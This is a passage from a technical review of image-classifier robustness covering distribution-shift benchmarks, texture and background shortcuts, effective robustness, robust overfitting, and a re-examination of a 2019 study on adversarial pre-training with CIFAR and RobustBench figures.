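Few of these works discuss pre-training, so most of the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Explanation | Standard pre-training | Adversarial pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | No clear help. Nothing in it lowers the network's sensitivity to many small changes. | Should help, if fine-tuning keeps the sensitivity low. |
| Non-robust features | Little help. It rewards fragile features as much as robust ones. | Should help, if both tasks use similar robust features. |
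| Too little data | Should help, if the two datasets have structure in common. | Should help, under the same condition. |
| Too few parameters | Helps only if it makes larger networks practical. | The same. |
| Implicit bias | No lasting help. | May fade during long ordinary fine-tuning. |
| Random initial weights | Might help, by replacing random weights with learned ones. | Might help for the same reason. |
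| Superposition | Could hurt, if a broad dataset packs in more features. | Should help, if it reduces overlap. |
| Exponential misalignment | No help, judging by CLIP. | Should help, if it reduces the dimension. |

Of the explanations for this vulnerability, only the shortage of data gives a strong reason to expect pre-training on unaltered images to improve robustness. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues assumes a learner who starts out knowing nothing about the class centre, and pre-training on related images could supply part of that knowledge. The fine-tuning must then use that knowledge, so on this account standard pre-training followed by adversarial fine-tuning is more promising than ordinary training at both stages.

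The implicit-bias result, however, applies to every network that meets the conditions of the long-run limit, wherever training began. A robust starting point would therefore offer no protection against ordinary fine-tuning that continued for long enough. Real fine-tuning is short, so some robustness may survive, and the theorem does not apply to adversarial fine-tuning.

CLIP is the only case here that has been measured directly. Salvatore's group sampled images that CLIP matched to captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and found a participation ratio above 135,000, compared with about 20 for real photographs of such scenes. A meaningless string of letters gave about the same figure as the real captions. An image needed a similarity of 0.6 to the caption to count as a match, while real photographs typically reach about 0.3 for simple captions. Even at that strict threshold the samples looked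 like noise, so CLIP's training had not confined its classes to anything like the pictures that people would accept as examples of them.

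## Why does accuracy fall on new kinds of images?

Accuracy falls under distribution shift even though nobody has searched for the change that would reduce it most. The size of the drop depends on how the new images differ from the training images. Most of the evidence comes from networks trained on ImageNet, because several research groups have built test sets that keep some or all of ImageNet's classes but change other aspects of the images.

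### What changes in each test set

The simplest thing to change is image quality. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, ran ImageNet's validation photographs through 15 algorithms that imitate noise, blur, bad weather and digital faults such as heavy compression. Each algorithm has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the validation set, together called ImageNet-C. Networks are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the aim is to measure how they cope with unfamiliar ones. The score for a corruption $c$ compares the network's error rates $E_{s,c}$ at the five severities with those of AlexNet:

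$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, meaning it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it got 76.7% of the images wrong. On clean images its error rate was 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet. A second version of the score first subtracts each network's clean error, and ResNet-50 scored 105.0% on it. Corruption therefore raised ResNet-50's error rate slightly more than AlexNet's, and ResNet-50 made fewer errors on corrupted images because it was more accurate to begin with.

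Accuracy can fall even when a new test set is made as similar as possible to the old one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs from Flickr, the photo site that had supplied ImageNet. They chose photographs uploaded in a similar period and repeated the original labelling procedure with crowd workers. Accuracy on the resulting 10,000 images, now known as ImageNetV2, was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set. The best network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance could account for about one point of the drop. The newest networks lost slightly less than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning on the old test set had caused the drop.

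Recht's group suspects that the drop comes from the labelling step. Crowd workers picked out the images that showed a given class, and an image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. The group built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. Compared with the original validation images, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set with a mean selection frequency of 0.73, 3.2 points lower at 0.85 and 2.1 points higher at 0.93. Small choices about which photographs to keep can evidently change accuracy a lot. Selection frequency can't be the whole explanation, though, since the original images averaged only 0.71 and were still easier than the new ones at 0.73.

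ObjectNet shows objects in different poses and settings from those in ImageNet. Workers photographed household objects in their own homes, varying the viewpoint and rotation. 113 of ObjectNet's classes overlap with ImageNet's. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, put the loss of accuracy on ObjectNet at 40–45% for ImageNet-trained models.

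Two further sets replace ordinary photographs with other kinds of images. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches and line drawings, while ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a cartoon king penguin and a toy cheeseburger as examples. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet networks, and the best one without extra training data classified 57.8% of ImageNet-R correctly.

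Newer networks do much better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on six kinds of altered image, including ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and measured roughly the share of a model's correct answers that became errors. Across the six, that share averaged close to 50% for a standard ResNet-50 and 10.3% for the largest DINOv2 model, which was pre-trained with self-supervision on 142 million selected images. These averages are not directly comparable with the older drops on single test sets, but they indicate how much networks have improved. People still did better in a small test with six participants. Under the heaviest coloured masks, even the best models tested misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognised.

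### Texture instead of shape

One cause of these losses is that networks recognise objects by different cues from the ones people use. Standard networks do badly on silhouettes and edge drawings, which have a shape but little or no texture. That alone proves little, because a black outline on white looks unlike anything in the training set, and the network may fail for that reason. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, therefore made images in which shape and texture are both present and contradict each other:

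1. Take a photograph of an object, such as a cat, and a close-up of a texture, such as elephant skin. All four networks in the study must classify both correctly.
2. Use style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image in the style of another, to give the cat the elephant's skin.
3. Show the result to people for 300 milliseconds and to the networks, and have each choose among 16 categories.
4. Among the answers that match either the shape or the texture, count how many match each.

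| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Much of this preference comes from the training data, since texture is nearly enough to do well on ImageNet. The group tested a modified ResNet-50 that processed images only in patches of 9 by 9 pixels, so it could not use an object's overall shape. The correct class was still among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the unmodified network.

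To make networks rely less on texture, Geirhos and his co-authors repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The patch network's accuracy on these pictures was only 10.0%. A normal ResNet-50 trained on them classified 81% of the conflict images by shape, so the reliance on texture isn't built into the architecture. This training lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both versions together raised it to 74.6%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that training on both also lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%.

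Relying less on texture probably explains part of that improvement. But the repainted pictures also add variety to the training set, which could help for other reasons. The network trained only on the repainted pictures also did worse on blurred images than the standard one.

### Backgrounds and other shortcuts

Besides an object's texture, networks learn shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with what the label means. For example, pneumonia classifiers have relied on markings specific to the hospital that took the X-ray, and have done poorly on images from other hospitals.

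The Waterbirds dataset isolates the problem with pictures of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, land birds appear over land and water birds over water. A classifier that used only the background would correctly classify 95% of the training images, 50% of the evenly split test set and none of the birds on mismatched backgrounds. Ordinary training doesn't discourage this shortcut, and a test set with the same 95% match between birds and backgrounds would not reveal it.

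ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, allows a similar test with more varied objects. One of its test sets places each object on a background from another picture of the same class, and another uses a background from a random class. Both involve cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them comes from the background's link to the class. Moayeri and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds came from random classes instead of the same class.

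Shortcuts help explain why ObjectNet is so hard, since its photographs break the usual links between an object and its surroundings. Shortcuts explain less of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-C, where the corrupted photographs keep their backgrounds, and probably less of the drop on ImageNetV2, whose photographs come from the same source as ImageNet's.

### The line between old and new accuracy

If each network had its own textures and shortcuts, two networks with the same accuracy on ImageNet might do very differently on new images. Usually they do not. When researchers plot accuracy on the original test set against accuracy on a shifted one, with one point per network, the points lie close to a line. For ImageNetV2, Recht's group found, in percent:

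$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

Taori's group fitted such lines to 78 ordinary ImageNet networks and found that original accuracy explained nearly all the variation on ImageNetV2 ($r^2$ = 1.00 after rounding) and most of it on ObjectNet ($r^2$ = 0.95). In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found similar lines for satellite images and several alternative test sets for CIFAR-10. Even old methods such as nearest-neighbour classification fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images from the same source moved it along the same line.

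Recht and his co-authors offer a simple model of how a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty $\tau$ and every network a skill $s$, and the network classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

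Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to both sides gives a quantity that rises linearly with skill on any such test set, so its values on two test sets are also linearly related. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every network loses the same amount on this scale. For example, a loss of 0.35 lowers an accuracy of 80% to about 69% and one of 60% to about 46%, very close to the fitted line for ImageNetV2. Recht's group presents this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. The argument assumes that the same images are hard for every network, and the linear relationship should fail where that is false.

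Several exceptions are known:

- **Tissue from a new hospital.** On Camelyon17, a set of breast-tissue images, networks with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is pure guessing, to 95% on a new one.
- **Some synthetic noise.** Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images breaks the pattern, although adding fog does not.
- **Test sets built against one network.** ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Weaker networks score close to chance on it, and above ResNet-50's level each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A.
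- **Noisy labels.** Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong training labels combined with many irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher original accuracy do worse under shift.
- **Different training data.** On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, networks pre-trained on ImageNet follow a different line from those trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10 and satellite images the same pre-training leaves them on the common line. Zero-shot CLIP lies well above the line on several ImageNet shifts.

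### Effective robustness

Since original accuracy predicts so much, a network that scores higher under shift may simply be a better classifier overall. Taori and colleagues correct for this with effective robustness. They fit a baseline $\beta$ to networks trained without any special robustness method and subtract its prediction from the accuracy measured under shift:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}(f)\big)$$

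A positive value means that the network lies above the line. Take two invented networks that both get 62% on ImageNetV2, with Recht's line as the baseline:

| | Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 70% | 62% | 57.5% | +4.5 points |
| Network B | 78% | 62% | 66.4% | −4.4 points |

Network A is more robust in this sense, but not necessarily more useful. Suppose someone made it by applying a robustness method to an ordinary network with 76% original accuracy, for which the line predicts 64.2% under shift. The method would have produced positive effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both test sets. Taori's group therefore also reports relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes, here −2.2 points. A worthwhile method should score above zero on both measures.

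Some newer work, such as *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), instead uses "effective robustness" to mean shifted accuracy divided by original accuracy. That ratio still partly depends on original accuracy. On Recht's line, an ordinary network with 60% original accuracy has a ratio of 0.77 and one with 80% has a ratio of 0.86, although neither has any effective robustness in Taori's sense.

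Most methods designed to improve robustness did little to help with natural shifts, by Taori's measure. Among the non-standard networks, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24.

### Does resistance to attack help under shift?

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, but it does not help with the natural changes in re-collected test sets. Recht's group tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues on newly gathered images, and its results lay almost exactly on the common line. On ImageNetV2, the correlation between resistance to PGD attacks and effective robustness was −0.05.

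The results are better for neighbouring video frames, which a network can classify differently even though they look almost the same to a person. Taori's group scored each network on its worst frame within a short stretch of video. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. Their relative robustness was negative on both, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for ResNet-50 models, because adversarial training reduced their accuracy by more than the added stability increased it.

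Adversarial training helped most clearly on ImageNet-R. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of 5.7, so its absolute accuracy was also higher. The network that scored 57.8% had also trained on adversarial examples. A plausible reason is that adversarial training discourages reliance on fine detail, and drawings and sculptures lack the fine textures of photographs.

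Backgrounds are a different matter, because a small perturbation cannot turn a lake into a field. Moayeri and colleagues argue that adversarial training can even increase reliance on them. For a linear model with weights $\theta$ that predicts a number $y$, the worst squared error under attack is

$$\big(|y - \theta^\top x| + \epsilon \|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

where $q$ is 2 for an $\ell_2$ attack and 1 for an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Suppose a background feature always equals the object feature in training. A weight of 1 on the object and a weight of ½ on each feature then give identical predictions. The second choice reduces $\|\theta\|_2$ from 1 to 0.71, so an $\ell_2$ attacker does less damage when the model uses the background too. It leaves $\|\theta\|_1$ at 1, so against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker there is no such benefit. That changes if the background feature has larger values. If it is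 three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on the background alone gives the same predictions and cuts $\|\theta\|_1$ to a third.

Results from 20 adversarially trained ResNets are broadly consistent with this. When image backgrounds were replaced with ones from random classes, nine of the ten $\ell_2$-trained networks lost more accuracy than the standard networks, but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained networks did. A ResNet-50 trained against $\ell_2$ attacks with a limit of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, about twice the standard network's loss. Moayeri's group also reports that adversarially trained networks keep a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than standard networks do, but about the same fraction on ImageNet-C. The ObjectNet comparison is weaker evidence because adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy, and even ordinary networks with lower ImageNet accuracy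 tend to keep a smaller fraction of it on ObjectNet.

Robust accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for accuracy under natural shift. Photographing a chair from behind changes many colour values by far more than 8/255, so a guarantee within that limit does not cover the new picture. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, treats adversarial robustness as a proxy for robustness to some common corruptions, but only where the attack's distance measure suits the corruption.

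Accuracy under shift is no substitute for robust accuracy either, because it is an average over changes that nobody chose to cause errors. For example, later attacks defeated a defence called adversarial logit pairing. Yet when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it on sequences of frames made by altering a photograph a little at a time, it made a network change its answer between frames 41% less often.

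## What did the 2019 study of pre-training and robustness find, and has it held up?

*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) compared object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a picture, with and without pre-training on ImageNet. Detectors that started from random weights took longer to train but ended up just as accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues replied in the 2019 study, accepting this result but arguing that pre-training makes networks more robust.

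### When training from scratch catches up

Kaiming He and colleagues trained a standard object detector, Mask R-CNN, on the roughly 118,000 training photographs in the COCO dataset for five lengths of time. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on both finding the objects and drawing boxes closely around them.

| Training steps on COCO | From scratch | Pre-trained on ImageNet |
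|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

After 180,000 steps, a normal length for fine-tuning, the pre-trained detector leads by 3.5 points, but the lead disappears with longer training. Comparing it with the longest run from scratch is fairer than it looks, because the pre-trained network has already gone through ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures about 100 times. COCO pictures are much larger than ImageNet's, and when training is measured in pixels, pre-training plus short fine-tuning and the long run from scratch each use about 9 trillion.

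Training from scratch still matched pre-training with only 10,000 COCO pictures, scoring 25.9 against 26.0, but with 1,000 pictures it scored 3.5 against 9.9. He's group concluded that ImageNet pre-training speeds up training but improves final accuracy only when there is little data for the target task.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that accuracy was the wrong measure. They also objected that longer training can replace pre-training only if the extra training does no harm, and it does harm when many of the training labels are wrong.

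### The adversarial experiment

The main experiment used adversarial training at both stages:

1. Shrink the ImageNet pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, and keep all 1,000 classes.
2. Train a Wide ResNet 28-10 on them adversarially. This network has 28 layers and ten times as many channels per layer as the basic version.
3. Fine-tune all its weights adversarially on CIFAR-10, or on the similar CIFAR-100 with its 100 classes, for five epochs, meaning five passes through the training set. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, is a low 0.001.
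4. Attack the test images with 20 steps of PGD, at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

| | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pre-training and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy barely changed. These results supported both He et al.'s finding and the reply to it.

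The gain came from adversarial pre-training. Hendrycks and colleagues report that pre-training without an adversary gave no substantial robustness, but they give no figures. Five epochs of adversarial fine-tuning at a low learning rate may also be too few to make an ordinary backbone robust, so their report does not show what longer fine-tuning could achieve.

The kind of attack also mattered. Earlier adversarial training on ImageNet had mostly used targeted attacks, which push each image towards one chosen wrong class. Hendrycks's group found that this did not give substantial robustness either and used untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network picks any wrong class. The difference is likely due to ImageNet's many similar classes. An untargeted attack can make the network mistake one breed of dog for another, whereas a targeted attack may have to make it mistake a dog for a teapot.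 Targeted attacks therefore often fail within the limit, and training on them teaches the network little about resisting attacks that succeed.

ImageNet contains many pictures of the things in CIFAR-10, so the pre-trained network might have been more robust simply because it had seen more examples of its target classes. In one control, the group removed 153 related classes from ImageNet and repeated the experiment with a smaller network, a Wide ResNet 40-2. Robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 percentage points. They called this a quick check, but it suggests that most of the benefit does not depend on having the same objects in both datasets.

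For the other control, they froze the backbone and adversarially trained only a new final layer. Robust accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly above adversarial training from scratch. So a classifier could be fairly robust even when its features had never been adjusted to CIFAR images. Fine-tuning the whole network added another 10.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 on CIFAR-100, which means much of the final result depended on adapting the backbone.

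### Wrong labels and uneven classes

The 2019 study also used "robustness" for two problems that involve no attacker and no altered images. Both sets of experiments used standard pre-training, so their results are not evidence about adversarial examples.

The first problem is wrong labels in the training set. For a corruption strength $s$ and $K$ classes, the group replaced labels according to the matrix

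$$C = (1-s)\,I + \frac{s}{K}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the probability that a label of class $i$ becomes class $j$. In other words, a label stays as it is with probability $1-s$, and otherwise a random draw from all the classes replaces it. The draw sometimes returns the correct class, so on CIFAR-10 a strength of 0.6 makes 54% of the labels wrong.

They trained networks at 11 corruption strengths from 0 to 1, plotted the test error against the strength and reported the area under the curve. No method can reach zero on this measure without some trusted labels, because at full strength the labels contain no information and the error on CIFAR-10 is about 90%. A method that made no mistakes up to a strength of 0.9 would still score 4.5%.

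| | No correction | Forward correction | Gold Loss Correction, 5% trusted labels | Gold Loss Correction, 10% trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 28.7% | 25.5% | 14.0% | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained | 15.9% | 15.7% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 55.4% | 52.6% | 46.8% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained | 39.1% | 42.8% | 33.7% | 28.4% |

Forward correction estimates how often one class is mislabeled as another and adjusts the loss to match. Gold Loss Correction does the same using a small set of trusted labels. Pre-training alone did better than training from scratch with Forward correction, and on CIFAR-100, adding Forward correction to a pre-trained network made it perform worse. Gold Loss Correction did better with pre-training and 5% trusted labels than without pre-training and 10% trusted labels.

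Training for longer, as He proposed, can make test performance worse when labels are corrupted. A network tends to learn correct labels early, because they are consistent across similar images and form general patterns. Wrong labels contradict those patterns, so the network can fit them only by memorising individual images, and a long run gives it time to do so. In a demonstration with 60% label corruption, test performance got worse as training continued. A pre-trained network already has useful features, so it needs only a short fine-tuning, which can end before it memorises much.

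That explanation also reveals a weakness in the comparison. The networks trained from scratch ran for 100 epochs at an initial learning rate of 0.1, while the uncorrected pre-trained ones ran for 10 epochs at 0.001. Part of the gain may come from the shorter training and lower learning rate, and stopping the networks trained from scratch at their best point would have given a stronger baseline. Better features probably matter too, since pre-training roughly halved the error area on CIFAR-10 even with Gold Loss Correction, which already reduces the harm from wrong labels.

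The benefit depended on the pre-training data. Removing the 153 related classes from ImageNet left the CIFAR-10 result about as good as before, at 14.5%. Replacing ImageNet with Places365, a dataset of scenes, gave areas of 19.3% on CIFAR-10 and 49.5% on CIFAR-100. Places365 improved the CIFAR-100 result by 5.9 points, compared with 16.3 for ImageNet.

The second problem is class imbalance, where some classes have far more training images than others. The group cut CIFAR-10 so that its classes ranged from 5,000 images down to 250, and CIFAR-100 so that its classes ranged from 500 down to 25. In the first of seven versions of the imbalanced CIFAR-10, ordinary training had a test error of 23.7%. SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of rare classes by blending neighbouring images, reduced it to 19.7%, and pre-training reduced it to 8.0%. On the rare classes alone, the errors were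 26.0%, 21.7% and 8.8%. Pre-training beat SMOTE by 8.5 to 11.8 points across the seven versions, and removing the related ImageNet classes raised its error by only 2.1 points.

These gains are large, but they contradict He's conclusion less than they seem to. Removing images from some classes also makes the dataset smaller, and He's group had found that pre-training raises accuracy when data is scarce. In the example that Hendrycks and colleagues plotted, pre-training reduced the error on every class, including the common ones. The experiment therefore shows that pre-training is very useful for a small, uneven dataset, but it doesn't separate the effect of unevenness from that of size.

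### The 57.4% under stronger attacks

The adversarial result is easier to check, because other researchers have attacked the same network. Attacks stronger than 20 steps of PGD lower its robust accuracy by at most a few points:

- **PGD with 100 steps.** Robust accuracy fell from 57.4% to 57.2%.
- **PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts.** Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, ran this attack on 1,000 test images. An image counts as robust only if it survives every restart, and 52.9% did. The appendix to the 2019 study includes this result.
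- **AutoAttack.** RobustBench lists the network at 54.92%.

AutoAttack's figure is higher than Mosbach's, but the difference is within the margin of error on Mosbach's figure, which is about 3 points either way because he used only 1,000 images. The higher figure therefore does not necessarily mean that AutoAttack is the weaker attack.

The baseline also has to be tested against the stronger attack. The 2019 study's CIFAR-10 figures for adversarial training from scratch match those published by Mądry and colleagues to the decimal, so they probably come from that work. RobustBench lists Mądry's network at 44.04% under AutoAttack. The gap between the two networks is then 10.9 points, only slightly less than the original 11.6. Gradient masking therefore cannot explain the gain, and the remaining doubt is about the baseline.

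### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers can usually train for a long time without harm, because test accuracy levels off or keeps rising slowly even after the network has fitted its training set. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that long adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy, an effect they called robust overfitting. When they repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy jumped to 56.8% just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then fell for the rest of the run to 48.6%.

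The network keeps improving on attacked training images while it gets worse on attacked test images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that after 200 epochs, a smaller network, a ResNet-18, resisted attacks on 84% of its training images but only 43% of the test images. In ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy is always below 10 points. Much of the resistance the network learns on its training images does not carry over to new ones.

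Rice and colleagues saw the same pattern on four datasets and under both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits. Clean accuracy does not reveal the problem. On CIFAR-10, it rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, while robust accuracy fell by 8 points. Lowering the learning rate gradually instead of in sudden cuts did not prevent the problem.

The remedy is early stopping: saving the network at intervals and keeping the version with the highest robust accuracy on images set aside for this purpose. Choosing the version by its test score would slightly inflate the reported accuracy, but the group found that the difference was small. With 1,000 training images set aside, a ResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the best version chosen on the test set. Stronger weight decay and two ways of altering the training images did not improve much on early stopping. Only adding a large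 set of extra images with machine-made labels clearly did.

The 2019 study's baseline, which was trained from scratch, shows signs of robust overfitting. Hendrycks and his co-authors noted that such networks reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images but only 45.8% on attacked test images. They took this as evidence that the target task had too little data, which pre-training could make up for. They may well be right, but the gap also means the baseline had probably trained past its best point. The pre-trained network was fine-tuned for only five epochs at a low learning rate, so it had far less opportunity to overfit to CIFAR-10. The two networks therefore differed in when training stopped as well as in whether they were pre-trained.

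### How much of the gain remains

Stopping the baseline's training early removes nearly all of the CIFAR-10 gain under PGD. Rice and colleagues did this with plain adversarial training and reached 57.7% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD, about the same as the pre-trained network's 57.4%. Their network reached 56.8% against their own, slightly stronger version of the attack. In the experiments on adversarial weight perturbation, the best version of another network trained from scratch reached 56.1%.

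AutoAttack leaves a somewhat larger difference:

| Network | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, from scratch | Wide ResNet 34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| *Adversarial Weight Perturbation*, plain adversarial training, best version | Wide ResNet 34-10 | 86.07% | 52.60% |
| Rice and colleagues, stopped early | Wide ResNet 34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
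| Hendrycks and colleagues, adversarial pre-training | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 87.11% | 54.92% |

The gain from pre-training shrinks by 86%, from 10.9 points to 1.5, when measured against Rice's network, and to 2.3 points against the other network whose training was stopped at a good point. The pre-trained network also has higher clean accuracy, by 1.0 to 1.8 points. The 2019 study had presented the clean accuracies as equal, but early stopping slightly lowers clean accuracy in exchange for robustness, and the pre-trained network avoided that loss.

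Neither figure cleanly measures what pre-training adds, because the architectures differ. A layer's weights grow with the square of its width, so a Wide ResNet 34-20 has about five times as many weights as a 28-10. Larger networks are usually more robust after adversarial training, and Rice and colleagues found that this remains true with early stopping. Their network therefore had an advantage unrelated to pre-training. The architecture behind the 57.7% is also uncertain. Rice and colleagues describe it as a 28-10 and as the same network that TRADES used, but RobustBench lists the TRADES network as a 34-10.

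The RobustBench leaderboard allows a rough correction for network size. It includes three later methods that use no extra data and appear at both 34-10 and 34-20. The larger network is more robust by 0.7 to 0.8 points each time. Subtracting that from Rice's 53.42% gives 52.6% to 52.7%, almost exactly the figure for the 34-10 trained from scratch. A 28-10 is a little smaller, so at equal size the advantage of adversarial pre-training on CIFAR-10 is probably between 2 and 3 points. This estimate assumes that size helps plain adversarial training as much as it helps the later methods. An exact answer would require training a Wide ResNet 28-10 from scratch, using held-out images to decide when to stop, and testing it with AutoAttack.

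More of the gain from pre-training may survive on CIFAR-100. When Rice and colleagues stopped training a ResNet-18 at its best point, its accuracy against ten steps of PGD was 28.1%. That is 3.8 points above the 2019 baseline and 5.4 below the pre-trained network's 33.5%. Here the pre-trained network is the larger one, a Wide ResNet 28-10, so 5.4 points probably overstates the benefit. A larger benefit than on CIFAR-10 would make sense, because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with CIFAR-10's 5,000.

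The stronger baselines also change how the frozen-backbone control should be interpreted. Its 46.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 narrowly beat training from scratch in 2019, but it is about 10 points below that of a network whose training was stopped at the right time, under the same kind of attack. The control is still evidence that robust features can transfer to a new dataset, but it doesn't show that training a new final layer is enough to match full adversarial training.

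If pre-training helped only by limiting overfitting, its advantage should shrink when both networks have another protection against overfitting. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* provides a test of this. During training, its method perturbs both the images and the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss, so that the network learns to tolerate small changes in its weights. The method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.60% to 54.04% for a network trained from scratch with plain adversarial training, and from 54.92% to 57.39% for a pre-trained network. The difference between them grew from 2.3 points to 3.4, although the network trained from scratch was again the larger one. Pre-training evidently does more than shorten training on the target data.

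Better training methods can still outweigh that contribution. A network trained from scratch with TRADES and weight perturbation reached 56.17%, more than the original pre-trained network, which was 60th on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list by April 2026.

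## Does ordinary pre-training protect against adversarial attacks?

Most people who use a pre-trained classifier download a backbone trained on unaltered images and fine-tune it on unaltered images of their own, without generating any adversarial examples. The 2019 study gave no figures on how well such pre-training protects against attack. Other groups have since measured this, using attacks that range from changes of half a brightness level per colour value to coloured shapes laid over the whole picture.

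### Fine-tuned networks and networks trained from scratch

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of seven datasets, once from random weights and once from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, with no adversarial images at either stage. On CIFAR-10, both networks reached about 95% clean accuracy. Under a ten-step PGD attack, accuracy fell to 57.33% for the network trained from scratch and 1.34% for the pre-trained one.

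The paper gives the limit for this attack as $\epsilon = 0.5$ without a unit. The scale is almost certainly 0 to 255, because on a 0-to-1 scale an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey. On the 0-to-255 scale, the attack can change each colour value by at most half a level, which is a sixteenth of the usual 8/255 and too small for an ordinary image file to record.

The attack was also weak for its size. Its ten steps together cover only 1.25 times the limit, which is not enough to cross the allowed range from one end to the other. Zhang's group also ran AutoAttack at the same limit. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the network trained from scratch, then that of the pre-trained one:

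| Dataset | Clean | PGD, ten steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% / 95.5% | 57.3% / 1.3% | 18.6% / 0.4% |
| Pets | 60.6% / 89.8% | 40.2% / 15.7% | 5.6% / 1.0% |
| NICO (objects in varied settings) | 81.3% / 94.3% | 53.5% / 28.3% | 13.1% / 5.6% |
| Flowers | 61.3% / 92.0% | 56.0% / 27.9% | 3.5% / 11.4% |
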